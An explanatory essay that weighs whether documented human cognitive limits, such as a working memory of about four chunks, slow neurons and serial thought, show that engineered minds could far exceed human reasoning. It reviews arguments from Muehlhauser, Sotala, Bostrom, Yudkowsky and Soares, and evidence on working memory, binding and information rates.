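# Do the known limits of human thinking show that engineered minds could far exceed human reasoning?

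## The argument from human limits and the reply that they are trade-offs

Psychologists have found that an adult can hold about four unrelated items in mind at once, follows roughly one line of deliberate thought at a time, misremembers past events and calculates slowly. Some writers on artificial intelligence argue from these limits that an engineered mind with looser ones could reason far better than any person. An engineered mind here means a reasoning system that people build, whether a present AI model or a possible later one. Other researchers reply that a limit often comes with a benefit, such as fast learning or good generalisation from a few examples, and that an engineered mind may face the same trade-off.

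Working memory is the small store that keeps information available while a person is using it, such as the running total in a long sum. It holds chunks, which are groups of elements that memory treats as one item. Most adults can treat the digits 1, 9, 4 and 5 as a single date, while a small child has to remember four separate digits. A cognitive bottleneck is a stage of thinking whose small capacity limits what the whole mind can do. A stage with a small capacity is not a bottleneck if thinking rarely requires more than that capacity. Fluid reasoning is the ability to solve new problems that stored knowledge does not answer, and it is the kind of reasoning most at stake in this dispute.

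A design fault is a limit that persists because of how the brain evolved and that could be removed without a comparable loss. A trade-off is a limit that comes with a benefit, which would be lost if the limit were removed.

### The argument step by step

The argument rarely appears in print as a list of premises, but its defenders rely on something like the following, where L stands for any one limit:

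1. People have limit L.
2. L comes from human biology and need not bind other minds.
3. L restricts how well people reason.
4. Removing L costs nothing of similar value.
5. So a built mind could reason far better than people do.

Few people deny that human beings have such limits, though psychologists argue about their size. Most writing in favour of the argument defends the claim that the limits come from biology. The argument also depends heavily on the claim that a mind could lose a limit without becoming comparably worse in some other way, but this gets much less attention. If that claim is false for some limit, a mind without that limit would be better in one respect and worse in another, as one would expect of two different minds.

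The argument also concludes more than its premises support. Even if all four are true, they show only that a mind like ours without L would reason better. To show that it would reason far better, someone has to measure how much L impairs our reasoning. The first of three separate claims is that a machine may exceed people at one component of thinking, such as storage. The second is that it may exceed them in reasoning, on problems that draw on many components together, and the third is that it may do so by a great margin. A calculator is enough to establish the first claim, at least for arithmetic, but it doesn't show whether either claim about reasoning is true.

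Amdahl's law, a formula from computer engineering, shows that a large improvement to one part of a system can improve the whole much less. If a fraction f of a program's work can run in parallel, then n processors finish the job 1/((1 − f) + f/n) times as fast as one processor. A thousand processors give a speedup of just under 2 if half the work is parallel, and about 9.9 if nine tenths is. Sotala (2012), in *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds*, raises the law as a caution about how much speed a digital mind could get from parallel hardware. He adds that in practice people use extra processors to take on larger problems, or the same problem in finer detail, which increases the parallel share. The law is only an analogy here, because it concerns running time and good reasoning involves more than speed. Still, anyone who infers a thousandfold better reasoner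 from a thousandfold better component assumes that f is extremely close to 1.

How far engineered minds could exceed humans at a task also depends on headroom, the distance between the best human performance and the best possible performance. Noughts and crosses has no headroom, since plenty of adults play it perfectly. How much headroom there is in scientific research or persuasion is an empirical question, and the list of human limits is not enough to answer it.

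### What the defenders claim

*Plenty of Room Above Us*, a chapter of an online book that Luke Muehlhauser began publishing in 2011, makes the case briefly. Nerve fibres carry signals at 75 metres per second or less, and a machine can pass signals about four million times as fast. The brain cannot quickly perform any computation that needs more than about a hundred steps in sequence. Skull size and metabolism limit the number of neurons, while engineers can add circuits to a machine until it is the size of a building. People form beliefs and pursue goals in ways that are far from optimal. A program can inspect and edit its own procedures, which people can barely do with their mental ones.

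The limit on sequential steps applies to quick thinking. A neuron that fires at most a hundred times a second can contribute at most about a hundred successive steps to a one-second judgement. People do carry out much longer computations, but slowly and deliberately, keeping intermediate results in working memory or on paper. The slowness of neurons therefore makes the small size of working memory matter more, because it forces long reasoning to pass through working memory.

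Muehlhauser's entry on rationality has held up less well. He expected designers to build machines from the start around approximations of ideal probabilistic reasoning. Developers of the most capable later systems instead trained large neural networks on data, which does not guarantee that the systems form sound beliefs. His final step, from machines' superiority at arithmetic to a similar superiority at general reasoning, is the weakest part of the chapter because his only support for it is that nothing rules it out in principle.

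Sotala writes that extra parallel processing power might not make a digital mind any faster, but could provide "something like a greater working memory equivalent". Such a mind could pursue more trains of thought at once and take more into account in a decision. His evidence is that brain size correlates with intelligence among rats, among humans and across species. The human correlation is modest. Bostrom and Sandberg (2008), in *The Wisdom of Nature*, put it at about 0.33, so brain size accounts for roughly a tenth of the variation in cognitive capacity between people. The correlation is also not direct evidence about working memory.

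Sotala also describes several "human handicaps". Some come from mental shortcuts. Asked how much a company will have grown in five years, people tend to answer the easier question of how fast it has grown so far, and overlook what might stop that growth. Other handicaps come from picturing every other mind as human, or from social life, where a belief that wins allies can be more useful than a true one. Sotala notes that people with higher general intelligence show less overconfidence and hindsight bias, which he takes as a sign that limited computing power causes at least some human errors. But he cautions that most of the advantages on his list, apart from hardware, require someone to understand the digital mind well enough to modify it, and he calls it an open question how far anyone could realise them.

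*How smart could a superintelligence get?*, an online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), suggests that a machine could think human-style thoughts 10,000 times as fast as a person. Transistors can switch billions of times a second, while the fastest neurons, by the supplement's figure, fire about a hundred times a second. At one billion switches a second, a transistor can switch ten million times between two neural spikes, the electrical pulses by which neurons signal. If reproducing one spike takes a thousand switches in sequence, the machine could still run 10,000 times as fast as the brain. At that rate it would finish a year's thinking in about 53 minutes.

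Yudkowsky and Soares regard these assumptions as generous to the brain because they allow hundreds of transistors to represent the state of a single neuron, and a thousand successive changes in those transistors for every spike. The thousand steps cover only passing on the spike, not the computation that determines whether the neuron fires. Yudkowsky and Soares concede that scientists have no consensus on that computation, but they would be surprised if it needed well over a thousand steps in sequence. They present the figure as what is physically possible with existing transistors, and say explicitly that it is not a prediction of what a detailed brain simulation would need.

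Changing the inputs does not weaken the argument much. If neurons fired a thousand times a second, or if each spike took ten thousand switches, the factor would drop to 1,000, which is still enormous. A bigger problem is that the factor measures only how fast human-style thought would run once a program for it exists. According to the supplement itself, the advantage begins when people work out how to get computers to do the right computations. Greater speed also would not enlarge working memory, so a mind that held four items would still hold four if it ran 10,000 times as fast. It would have vastly more time to take notes and try alternatives, which is very valuable. Sotala points out that even a 10 per cent edge in speed amounts to more than an extra month every year. But the calculation does not show whether extra time can substitute for a larger working memory.

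The third chapter of Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) distinguishes a mind that does what a human mind does but much faster, a system of many smaller minds that together outperform any existing one, and a mind whose thinking is better in quality at a comparable speed. It also lists our working memory, which holds four or five chunks, among the limits that digital hardware could lift. The 10,000-fold figure supports the possibility of the faster mind, but an argument from working memory is meant to show that a mind could think better, which needs separate evidence.

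### Why brains are hard to enlarge or speed up

There is good evidence that human limits on size and speed come from biology. The first obstacle is energy. Scientific American's *The Physical Limits to Genius* reports that the human brain makes up 2 per cent of body weight but uses 20 per cent of the calories a resting body burns, or 65 per cent in newborns. Communication accounts for four fifths of the energy the human cortex uses.

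Larger brains are harder to wire. In most mammals, larger brains have larger neurons, which pack less densely, so the axons, the fibres that connect them, have to be longer and signals take more time to arrive. Thicker axons carry signals faster, but doubling an axon's width doubles its energy use and adds only about 40 per cent to its speed. Larger brains therefore have fewer long-distance connections, and wiring still takes up a growing share of their volume. Primates partly avoid this problem because most of their cortical neurons stay small. The human brain holds 86 billion neurons in 1.4 kilograms, while a brain built on the rodent pattern would have to weigh 45 kilograms to hold the same number.

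Shrinking neurons makes their signals noisier. Neurons generate their pulses with ion channels, protein pores so small that heat alone can open or close them. These errors average out across many channels, but when there are few, a single accidental opening can set off a false signal. Simon Laughlin, a neuroscientist at Cambridge, calculated with colleagues that axons become too noisy to work at a diameter of about 150 to 200 nanometres, and axons in the grey matter of the cortex are already close to that. The size of the skull is also limited, because it has to fit through a pelvis narrow enough for upright walking.

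Machines avoid most of these limits. Childbirth doesn't restrict the size of a data centre, and engineers can extend its power supply. Distance also matters far less. At 75 metres per second, a signal takes about 1.3 milliseconds to cross ten centimetres of brain. In the same time, a signal four million times as fast covers 400 kilometres. Noise is the exception, since transistors also become unreliable as they shrink. According to Scientific American, below ten nanometres the presence or absence of a single boron atom could make a transistor behave unpredictably. But engineers can respond with a new design, whereas natural selection has to work with existing nervous systems.

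It is much less clear that the same physical constraints explain the limits that psychologists measure. A shortage of energy or room in the skull may well explain why nobody has 860 billion neurons, but it does not obviously explain why a brain with 86 billion can hold only four things in mind. Edward Bullmore, an imaging neuroscientist at Cambridge, and his collaborators found that, among 29 healthy people, those with the fastest and most direct communication between brain areas had the best working memory. This suggests that wiring is relevant, but it is a correlation in a small sample, and it concerns differences between people rather than the low capacity they all share. If that low capacity comes from the way neurons represent several things at once, a machine that represents things in a similar way could hit the same limit however much electricity it had.

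### The reply: what looks like a fault may be good economy

One version of the reply starts from the fact that thinking takes time and computation. Lieder and Griffiths (2019), in *Resource-rational analysis*, propose explaining how the mind works as the rational use of limited resources. Lieder (2020) defines rational thinking as following strategies that "make the best possible use of the mind's limited resources". The idea comes from work in artificial intelligence on the best program that a given machine can run. A resource-rational mind picks the strategy with the highest expected value among those it can run, after a deduction for the time and computation each one takes.

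The trade-off between accuracy and time can justify using a method that makes more errors. Suppose a correct decision is worth 10 points and each minute of thought subtracts 0.2. A rough shortcut takes one minute and is right 80 per cent of the time, so it yields an average of 8 − 0.2 = 7.8 points. A careful method takes ten minutes and is right 90 per cent of the time, so it yields 9 − 2 = 7. The shortcut scores higher even though it makes twice as many mistakes. A psychologist who counted only the mistakes would record a bias even though the person had chosen the better method.

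If the penalty for the same thinking fell to a tenth, however, the shortcut would yield 7.98 points and the careful method 8.8, so the careful method would be the better choice. Resource-rational analysis is evidence against the idea that human thinking is full of plain blunders, but it takes the shortage of time and computation as given and offers no reason to think that the shortage itself is beneficial. Sotala accepts that some biases may be the best that human computing resources allow, but concludes that a mind with more resources could stop relying on them.

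The reply needs stronger cases, in which more capacity would itself do harm. In 2011 the psychologists Thomas Hills and Ralph Hertwig argued that such cases are common. The Association for Psychological Science's *Why Aren't We Smarter Already?* introduces their view by comparing mental abilities to height. Few hearts could pump blood to a head eight feet off the ground, and on this view mental abilities face similar barriers.

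Some of these trade-offs arise within a single task. Suppose a person works towards one goal for t seconds, gaining a payoff F(t) that grows ever more slowly, and then takes T seconds to switch to another. The average payoff per second, F(t)/(t + T), peaks when the rate of further gain, F′(t), has fallen to that average. Hills and Hertwig illustrate this with F(t) = 1 − e^(−0.6t) and a switching time of five seconds, which puts the peak at about 2.9 seconds. Someone who gives up after one second gets about 28 per cent less than the best possible rate, and someone who persists for ten gets about 36 per cent less, so more focus helps the first person but hurts the second. Hills and Hertwig report a similar pattern for stimulants such as modafinil and amphetamine, which tend to help people with low baseline ability but often do little for more able people or worsen their performance.

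Any mind with finite time has to decide when to abandon a line of work, so a machine would face this curve too, but its performance would not be limited to the human level. With a switching time of half a second, the same formula gives a peak at about 1.1 seconds and nearly three times the payoff per second.

Other trade-offs hold between abilities. People with a large working-memory capacity, for instance, often fail to notice their own name in a conversation they are ignoring. If two abilities both show diminishing returns, and evolution has already found the best balance between them, improving one further loses more in the other than it gains. Hills and Hertwig consider a "supermind", enhanced in every ability, extremely unlikely, though they do not claim that the human mind is optimal or beyond improvement. Their judgement concerns enhanced human brains. It also applies to built minds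 where the trade-off comes from the problem or the method of computation, but not where it comes from the size of the pelvis or the food supply.

### The evolutionary optimality challenge

Bostrom and Sandberg, both then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, had already turned this line of thought into a test, which they call the evolutionary optimality challenge. If a change would supposedly improve us, they ask why we have not already evolved that way. They accept three kinds of answer.

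The first is changed trade-offs, which arise because people now live in conditions very different from those in which they evolved. A brain with more mental energy would burn more calories, which was dangerous when food was scarce but matters little where it is plentiful. The second is value discordance, where people want something that natural selection did not favour. People value the control over reproduction that contraception gives them, and it is easy to see why evolution did not supply it. The third is evolutionary restrictions, or limits on what evolution could produce. High-performance silicon chips could hardly have evolved inside a brain, however useful they might have been.

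Restrictions also include dead ends that a gradual process cannot leave, and these are the clearest source of design faults. Bostrom and Sandberg give the example of the appendix. Losing it would probably have helped our ancestors, but each small reduction in its size makes infection more likely.

When no answer of these kinds is available, Bostrom and Sandberg advise being suspicious of a proposed improvement, because it may have a hidden drawback. *The Evolutionary Optimality Challenge* (Bostrom, Sandberg and van der Merwe, 2021) gives the example of mice that geneticists engineered to have better memory, which also turned out to be more sensitive to pain.

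These arguments are about enhancing human beings, and applying them to built minds is an extension. The challenge rests partly on the danger of altering an organism that nobody fully understands, and a new system would not have that organism's side effects. But the evidence from natural selection still applies to built minds. If a larger working memory improved thinking with few drawbacks, humans would have had a long time to evolve one, so the fact that they didn't is some evidence that it has drawbacks.

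There is a good answer for several of the limits on the defenders' lists. A machine can draw far more power than a body can. A designer who wants true theories has no reason to copy beliefs that were useful for winning allies. Machines can be faster because silicon is faster than nervous tissue. But Bostrom and Sandberg require anyone who appeals to a better material to show that evolution could not have reached the same ability by other means. The challenge therefore remains open for working memory, because silicon explains why evolution never gave us room for more chunks only if nervous tissue could not have provided it. A brain that stores a lifetime of memories is not obviously incapable of that.

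A recurring objection is that this way of thinking assumes evolution's results are closer to optimal than they are. Bostrom and colleagues answer that, if so, the only harm is false alarms, where people suspect changes that would have been safe. That is the right way to err for a doctor considering a new drug, but not obviously for someone forecasting what machines will be able to do, because each false alarm makes a removable limit look necessary and the forecast comes out too low.

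### Four questions about any limit

How much a particular human limit reveals about engineered minds depends on the answers to four questions.

1. How large is the limit? The figure can change with practice, with the material and with what the experimenter counts as one item. A limit that people get round with pencil and paper is smaller in effect than it looks in the laboratory.
2. Does it cause worse reasoning? People with less of some capacity may reason worse because both abilities depend on something else. Better evidence comes from changing the capacity, or the load on it, and seeing whether reasoning changes too.
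3. Why does it exist? If the reason is energy, skull size or an accident of ancestry, a machine can probably avoid it. If the reason lies in the problem or in the way a mind represents information, a machine may well share it.
4. What does a mind without it gain and lose? People with unusual abilities, computer models in which researchers vary the capacity, and machines that never had the limit can all help to answer this. A gain in the component alone is easy to find. The argument needs a large gain in reasoning, after subtracting whatever the limit had been buying.

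## Holding about four things in mind at once

For decades the usual figure for the size of working memory was seven. George Miller, an American psychologist, proposed it in 1956 after noticing that people can repeat back about seven random digits. He noticed a similar number in experiments where people hear one tone and have to say which of several it was. They can reliably tell apart about six tones, which amounts to roughly 2.5 bits of information, since each bit doubles the number of equally likely alternatives and 2^2.5 is about 5.7. But seven random digits carry about 23 bits. Frankland, Webb and colleagues report in *No Coincidence, George* that this mismatch, along with the variety of the tasks, kept Miller from believing that the two limits had a common cause.

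The estimate later fell because people can remember seven digits without holding seven separate chunks. Cowan (2001), in *The magical number 4 in short-term memory*, points out that people rehearse a list silently and use long-term memory to combine its items. The letters FBICBSIBMIRS are hard to repeat until someone notices the abbreviations FBI, CBS, IBM and IRS. That person then has only four chunks to hold, but an experimenter who counted letters would record twelve.

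To measure the store without this help, Cowan gathered experiments that make grouping hard. In some, people see a large array, or attend to something else while a list plays, so they have no time to form groups. In others, they repeat one word aloud throughout, which prevents silent rehearsal. He also looked for the point where errors or response times suddenly increase, which tends to be after about four items. These methods give an average of three to five chunks. Cowan's later article *The Magical Mystery Four* gives the same range for young adults.

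Steven Luck and Edward Vogel published one of the best-known tasks of this kind in 1997. Participants see coloured squares, wait about a second, and see a second display in which one square may have changed colour. They do well with up to three or four squares and much worse with more. Luck and Vogel also found that people could remember both the colour and the orientation of four objects, which suggested that the store holds whole objects rather than single features.

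The figure of four is less certain than this agreement suggests. Cowan acknowledges that few researchers measured chunks directly. Most instead chose tasks that should prevent people from grouping items, and assumed that each item was one chunk. His main defence of the figure is that many different tasks of this sort give nearly the same number. He also lists seven competing views, including that items are lost because they fade with time rather than because space is limited, that each kind of material has its own limit, and that short-term memory is not a separate faculty.

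A chunk can also be large. Someone who holds the word "inflation" in mind has quick access to much of what they know about prices, wages and central banks. Comparing four chunks with the bytes in a computer's memory therefore makes human working memory look smaller than it is.

### Slots or a shared resource

Psychologists also disagree about what limits visual working memory. On the slot view, it has three or four places, each of which holds at most one object. On the resource view, it has a limited resource that people can spread over any number of objects, so each additional object leaves less for the others and makes memory of them less precise.

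On the slot view, a person with K slots who sees N coloured squares has a K/N chance of having stored the relevant one, and otherwise guesses and is right half the time. With four slots, accuracy should be perfect up to four squares, then fall to 75 per cent at eight and about 67 per cent at twelve. But *Low-priority items are held in visual working memory* notes that this way of estimating capacity ignores partial information. Someone who remembers a square only as reddish will notice a change to green but may miss a change to orange.

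To measure precision, researchers ask people to reproduce a colour by pointing to it on a wheel. Errors spread out as the number of objects grows, which could mean either that memories become less precise, as the resource view predicts, or that people are mixing good memories with blind guesses. *No effect of monetary reward in a visual working memory task* summarises more telling evidence for the resource view. People remember an object more precisely when the experimenter is more likely to ask about it, and three or four indivisible slots would allow almost no such adjustment. Van den Berg and Ma (2018) favour a resource, but in *A resource-rational theory of set size effects in human visual working memory* they mention an experiment that points the other way, in which people had to report all six objects and seemed to have stored only about half.

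The dispute affects what the designer of an engineered mind would have to change. If people hold items in a fixed number of slots, we need to explain why there are so few, and a better mind would have more. If people instead divide a limited resource among the items, four is roughly the number at which memories become too blurred to pass psychologists' tests, and a designer could increase the resource without adding slots.

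### Does a small store make people reason worse?

Graeme Halford and his colleagues tested the limit on reasoning itself. In *How many variables can humans process?* (2005), they asked people to interpret graphs of statistical interactions, in which the effect of one variable depends on others. If a drug helps the young more than the old, treatment and age interact. If that difference is larger among women than among men, sex is a third interacting variable. Halford's team chose interactions because they are hard to break into smaller problems, so the number of variables determines how much a person has to consider at once.

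Accuracy and speed fell significantly between three variables and four, and with five variables people did no better than chance. The participants were academics accustomed to interpreting this type of data, according to a report quoted in the blog post *You can handle four variables at a time* (2005). Their confidence fell along with their performance (University of Queensland, 2005), so they seem to have had some idea that they were losing track.

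Halford's team concluded that people cannot process more than four variables at a time. But if each variable has two values, every extra variable doubles the number of conditions, from 16 with four variables to 32 with five, so some of the collapse in performance may come from the amount of material. Many problems outside the laboratory can also be split into smaller ones, which people can solve in turn. The University of Queensland warned about work that is hard to split this way, especially under time pressure, where an overloaded worker may fall back on a simplified version of the task and decide wrongly. Such cases matter, but nobody has established how many important problems are like them.

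A larger body of research compares people with one another. In 1990 Patrick Kyllonen and Raymond Christal studied four samples of people, using 15 tests of reasoning and six of working memory. The correlation between the two abilities was between 0.80 and 0.90, according to Hagemann, Ihmels and colleagues (2023) in *Fluid Intelligence Is (Much) More than Working Memory Capacity*. Kyllonen and Christal concluded that reasoning ability is little more than working-memory capacity.

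Later estimates of the correlation vary widely. Squaring a correlation gives the shared variance, the proportion of the differences between people in one ability that goes along with differences in the other. In 2005 Phillip Ackerman and colleagues averaged results from 86 samples and got a correlation of 0.48, or 23 per cent shared variance. Michael Kane and colleagues kept only 14 data sets, which dealt with fluid reasoning in particular and in which each ability was estimated from what several tests had in common. They got 0.72, or about 50 per cent. Klaus Oberauer and colleagues reanalysed Ackerman's data with methods they considered better and got 0.85, or 72 per cent.

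The method matters so much because any single test measures an ability imperfectly. Suppose two abilities correlate at 0.85, and each accounts for 60 per cent of the variance in scores on its own test. The two tests will then correlate at only 0.85 × 0.6 = 0.51. Kane and Oberauer estimated the correlation between the abilities, which is naturally higher than the average correlation between tests. Estimates can also be too high. Kyllonen and Christal used arithmetic in their tests of both reasoning and working memory, so anyone good at arithmetic had an advantage in both.

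Even a correlation of 0.85 would not show that a larger working memory improves reasoning. People who try harder may do better on tests of both memory and reasoning, good reasoners may find better ways to remember, or some general property of the brain may help with both. The correlations also come from people, most of whom can hold between three and five chunks, so they are a poor guide to how well a mind that could hold forty would reason.

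Control of attention may matter more than the number of items held in mind. Hagemann and colleagues report that repeating digits backwards is almost twice as closely related to intelligence as repeating them forwards. In another study they describe, tests of simple storage explained nothing about fluid reasoning beyond what tests combining storage with mental work already explained. A designer who only enlarged the store might therefore be improving the less useful part.

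### Training and overloading working memory

One way to test for a causal effect is to train people's working memory and see whether they reason better. In an early study, participants spent about 25 minutes a day, for 8 to 19 days, on a task called dual n-back, which requires them to keep comparing new items with ones from several steps earlier. Their reasoning scores rose more than those of people who did no training, suggesting that the training helped. Two later studies also trained some of their control groups, one using an n-back task that stayed at the same difficulty and the other using visual search. The people whose n-back task grew harder as they improved became much better at it but no better at reasoning than the controls, and in one of the studies their scores fell on six of eight reasoning measures.

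Monica Melby-Lervåg, Thomas Redick and Charles Hulme (2016) pooled 87 publications on such training, containing 145 group comparisons. Training improved performance on the practised or very similar tasks by about 0.8 of a standard deviation, and on other tests of working memory by about 0.3. The average effect on reasoning, reading and arithmetic was below 0.1. For nonverbal ability in adults, *Working memory training in healthy young adults* gives their estimate as 0.10 in comparisons with treated control groups, equivalent to 1.5 points on an IQ scale. Even that small gain is doubtful, because the five largest effects came from studies with fewer than 20 people per group, and in four of those studies the control group's scores fell by more than the trained group's rose.

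These results are a good reason not to pay for a training programme, but they are weaker evidence about the effect of larger stores. Training raised scores on other working-memory tests by only 0.3 of a standard deviation. If working memory affected reasoning with a strength of 0.8, as the highest correlations might suggest, that gain should have raised reasoning by about 0.24. The observed effect is less than half as large, which counts against Kyllonen and Christal's conclusion. *Is the Link from Working Memory to Analogy Causal?* also reports that training improved working memory but not analogical reasoning. It notes, however, that such a null result may occur because training fails to change the relevant capacity, or because researchers test a kind of reasoning with no clear connection to it.

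Researchers can more easily do the opposite and overload working memory. Hagemann and colleagues had 60 students solve puzzles by choosing the missing piece of a pattern, while a metronome ticked once a second. At each tick, some students called out a random digit, which keeps attention busy. Others counted from one to four repeatedly, pressed four keys in a circle, or ignored the metronome. Only the random digits lowered scores, and this accounted for 15 per cent of the variance in scores. When the researchers replaced the puzzles with tests of working memory, the extra tasks accounted for 40 per cent. If the puzzles measured only working memory, the two effects should have been similar.

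Hagemann and colleagues infer that working memory and other factors both affect reasoning. Both conclusions are reasonable, although the sample was small and the percentages depend partly on how noisy each test is. But showing that a memory load hurts reasoning does not show that extra capacity would help it, because losing capacity could do harm even if adding more did very little.

### Why the store is so small

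Whether an engineered mind would share this limit depends on what causes it. Frankland and colleagues doubt that a shortage of storage alone can explain it, given how much people keep in long-term memory. One alternative is interference, in which similar items in memory disrupt each other. Most readers know every word of "the mouse the cat the dog bit chased hid" but lose track of which animal did what. The sentence has only three animals and three verbs, but the animals play such similar roles that they are hard to keep apart.

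An ordinary computer program avoids interference by storing each item at its own address, so storing one item does not change the others. Neural networks do not automatically have that protection, because they use many of the same units to represent different things. Interference would therefore limit some engineered minds but not others, depending on how they store information.

Van den Berg and Ma explain the limit by the energy the brain uses to remember things precisely, since a more precise memory requires more neural activity. They suggest that for each object the brain chooses the precision J that minimises p·c(J) + λJ, where p is the probability of needing the object, c(J) is the expected penalty for errors at that precision, and λ is the weight on neural activity. In this model, the brain stops adding precision when the extra accuracy no longer justifies the extra activity, not when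 a fixed supply runs out.

In a simplified example where the penalty is 1/J, the best precision is √(p/λ). If λ is 0.01, the best precision is 10 for a single object that the person will certainly need. With four objects, each equally likely to be the one needed, it drops to 5 for each, and with sixteen it drops to 2.5. Memories become less precise as objects are added, even though no fixed resource has run out.

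Van den Berg and Ma fitted the model, with a more flexible penalty, to nine experiments. Where every object was equally likely to be tested, it fitted better than a model in which people divide a fixed total precision equally among the objects. The estimated total rose and then fell as objects were added, peaking at about 3.5 objects on average, whereas a fixed supply would keep it constant. Where some objects were more likely to be tested than others, however, the model did not do clearly better than a rival in which people divide a fixed total in the best way. If people choose how much precision to use, a larger reward should lead them to use more, but *No effect of monetary reward in a visual working memory task* reports that it did not.

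If van den Berg and Ma are right, an engineered mind could largely escape the limit. In the simplified example, if each unit of precision took a hundredth of the energy, the optimal precision would be ten times higher. This would also be a good answer to Bostrom and Sandberg's evolutionary optimality challenge, since a machine can use more energy than our ancestors could spare.

### The binding problem

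Frankland and colleagues offer an explanation that would apply to machines too. If a mind had one unit each for red, blue, square and circle, a picture of a red square and a blue circle would activate all four units, but so would a picture of a blue square and a red circle. The mind could tell which features were present but not which ones belonged together, a difficulty known as the binding problem.

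A mind could keep track of which colour goes with which shape by having a separate unit for every combination, such as one for red squares. With two colours and two shapes, that takes only four units, but with ten colours, ten shapes and ten positions it takes 1,000, compared with 30 if each feature has its own unit. Such a mind would also learn slowly, because what it learned about red squares would not carry over to red circles. Reusable units for separate features, which Frankland and colleagues call compositional, let people represent a purple triangle the first time they see one. But the mind then has to keep a temporary record of which features go together. If each colour goes with one shape, two colours and two shapes can pair up in only two ways, but four of each can pair up in 24 ways and eight of each in 40,320.

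Generalising also makes items easier to confuse. A mind that represents red and orange similarly can apply what it knows about one to the other, but may also mistake one for the other. In Frankland and colleagues' simplest model, the similarity of two values a distance d apart is e^(−2d/μ), and a larger μ spreads learning more widely. The chance of retrieving an item is proportional to its similarity to the cue. With μ at 4, the mind will almost never confuse two values 100 steps apart. But if it has to distinguish all 256 values in the model at once, each has close neighbours, and even without noise the mind retrieves the right one only about a quarter of the time.

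Frankland and colleagues then added a little noise and varied the similarity between codes. With almost no similarity, the model could convey 8 bits, enough to identify any one of the 256 items. As similarity increased, performance fell towards a maximum of about 3 bits, however many items there were, which is close to Miller's 2.5 bits. A neural network they built on the same principles also began to fail at the coloured-squares task at about three items. Chunks fit this account too, because a familiar date has its own code that overlaps little with others, while a new combination has to rely on reusable parts.

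The paper is a preprint, and its claim that the trade-off applies to any finite information-processing system goes beyond what its models establish. The models keep the length of the code fixed, and Frankland and colleagues accept that a longer code can compensate for similarity. Eight extra bits could give each of 256 items an exact label, a negligible addition for a machine. The trade-off also disappears without noise. Frankland and colleagues maintain that a tiny amount of noise brings it back, but they leave some of the supporting analysis to a later version. Their argument makes it likely that an engineered mind with reusable representations would face some such trade-off, but it does not show that the limit would be four items.

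AI models that interpret images provide a partial test of whether more computing resources remove the limit, because they have far more than the task seems to need. Frankland and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which such models had limits about as strict as those of people taking in a display quickly. *Formalizing the Binding Problem* (2026) reports that artificial vision models bind features markedly worse than the brain does, especially when objects are crowded together or share features. In *Visual symbolic mechanisms*, Assouel, Campbell and Webb (2025) found that models of this type keep track of objects by their positions, and traced binding errors to failures in this mechanism. Size alone has not removed the problem, but engineers may be able to repair the mechanism, so it is too early to conclude that generalising makes these errors unavoidable.

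### Practice, pen and paper

People already have ways around a small working memory. Anders Ericsson and William Chase trained a student, Steve Faloon, and the three reported in 1980 that his digit span had risen from 7 to about 79 over more than 230 hours of practice. Faloon, a runner, turned groups of three or four digits into running times, so that 3492 became 3 minutes 49.2 seconds, a near-record time for the mile. He then arranged these groups into larger ones.

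Faloon's working memory had not grown. When the experimenters gave him letters instead of digits, his span fell back to about six. He had spent hundreds of hours learning to form large chunks from one kind of material. Such chunking is very useful in a profession where the same patterns keep coming up, but much less useful for fluid reasoning, where the problems are new.

Pen and paper help with any material. Someone with the 32 averages for a five-way interaction can calculate it by repeated subtraction. Subtracting the averages in pairs gives 16 differences, subtracting those in pairs gives eight, and so on until one number is left after 31 subtractions. Each step uses only two numbers, so a patient schoolchild could follow the procedure, although the academics Halford tested could not interpret such an interaction from a graph.

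In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), the physicist David Deutsch argues much more generally that people are universal explainers, who can understand anything that has an explanation. He compares them to a general-purpose computer, which can run any program if it has enough time and memory. Extra speed or memory would help, but people can get both from their tools. On this view, no engineered mind could have an idea that people could never understand.

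The child who does the 31 subtractions gets the right number but may not understand what it means. Deutsch could reply that understanding comes from better concepts rather than more working memory. A good theory may replace five tangled variables with one or two that matter, which is a form of chunking, and science has often advanced this way. But a small working memory is a greater handicap in finding such a theory than in using it, because people often need to hold several ideas in mind together to see how they fit.

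Written notes are a slow substitute for holding ideas in mind when a problem requires combining them. Suppose a researcher has 1,000 notes, and the solution lies in combining two of them. The notes form 499,500 pairs, so checking one pair a second would take almost six days without a break. If the solution requires three notes, checking every combination would take more than five years. Researchers do not check every combination, because they remember enough to guess which ideas are worth trying together. But they still have to reread a note before it can prompt a thought, which is slower than combining ideas already in mind.

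A mind with a larger working memory would have more combinations of ideas to consider. Four items form six pairs and forty items form 780, so a mind with ten times our capacity would need 130 times as many comparisons to consider every pair. A fast machine might well manage this, though nobody knows how much computation it takes to judge whether two ideas fit together. Even if Deutsch is right that people could eventually understand whatever such a machine discovered, the machine might still make discoveries in a day that would take people a century.

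## Following one line of thought at a time

People apparently can't follow several lines of thought at once, each with its own few items in working memory. If they could, having a small working memory would matter less. Someone who tries to draft a letter while working out a tax bill switches between the two, and even chess grandmasters examine candidate moves one after another. An engineered mind that could pursue a thousand lines at once would seem to have a huge advantage.

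### Ten bits per second

In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, Zheng and Meister (2024) give a widely reported estimate that suggests the human mind is slow: human behaviour carries about 10 bits of information per second, while the senses take in about a billion. Picking out one of eight equally likely objects takes three bits, since each bit halves the number of possibilities. When some outcomes are more likely than others, the average information is lower, so a coin that lands heads nine times in ten yields only 0.47 bits per toss.

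Zheng and Meister, neuroscientists at the California Institute of Technology, apply this to behaviour such as typing. An expert types 120 words a minute, which is ten characters a second at five characters a word. If 32 keys were equally likely, each keystroke would carry five bits, but English is so predictable that a reader can often guess the next letter, so each character carries only about one bit. The typist therefore produces about 10 bits per second. Typists slow down sharply when copying random letters, which shows that they rely on this predictability.

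The limit does not seem to come from the fingers. In blindfolded speedcubing, a competitor inspects a scrambled Rubik's cube and then solves it without looking. The cube has about 2⁶⁵ possible arrangements, so identifying one takes about 65 bits. One record holder inspected the cube in 5.5 seconds, a rate of 11.8 bits per second, before making any moves. A memory champion who learned 1,467 binary digits in five minutes took in 4.9 bits per second, and another who memorised a shuffled pack of cards in under 13 seconds took in 17.7. Other tasks give higher figures, including 28 to 45 for reading and 30 to 50 for recognising drawings of objects. Ten bits per second is therefore a rough order of magnitude, and a person may exceed it several times over.

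For the senses, Zheng and Meister start with the cones, the eye's cells for daylight vision. One cone can transmit about 270 bits per second, so the six million cones in an eye can together transmit about 1.6 billion. That is about 100 million times the typist's 10 bits per second.

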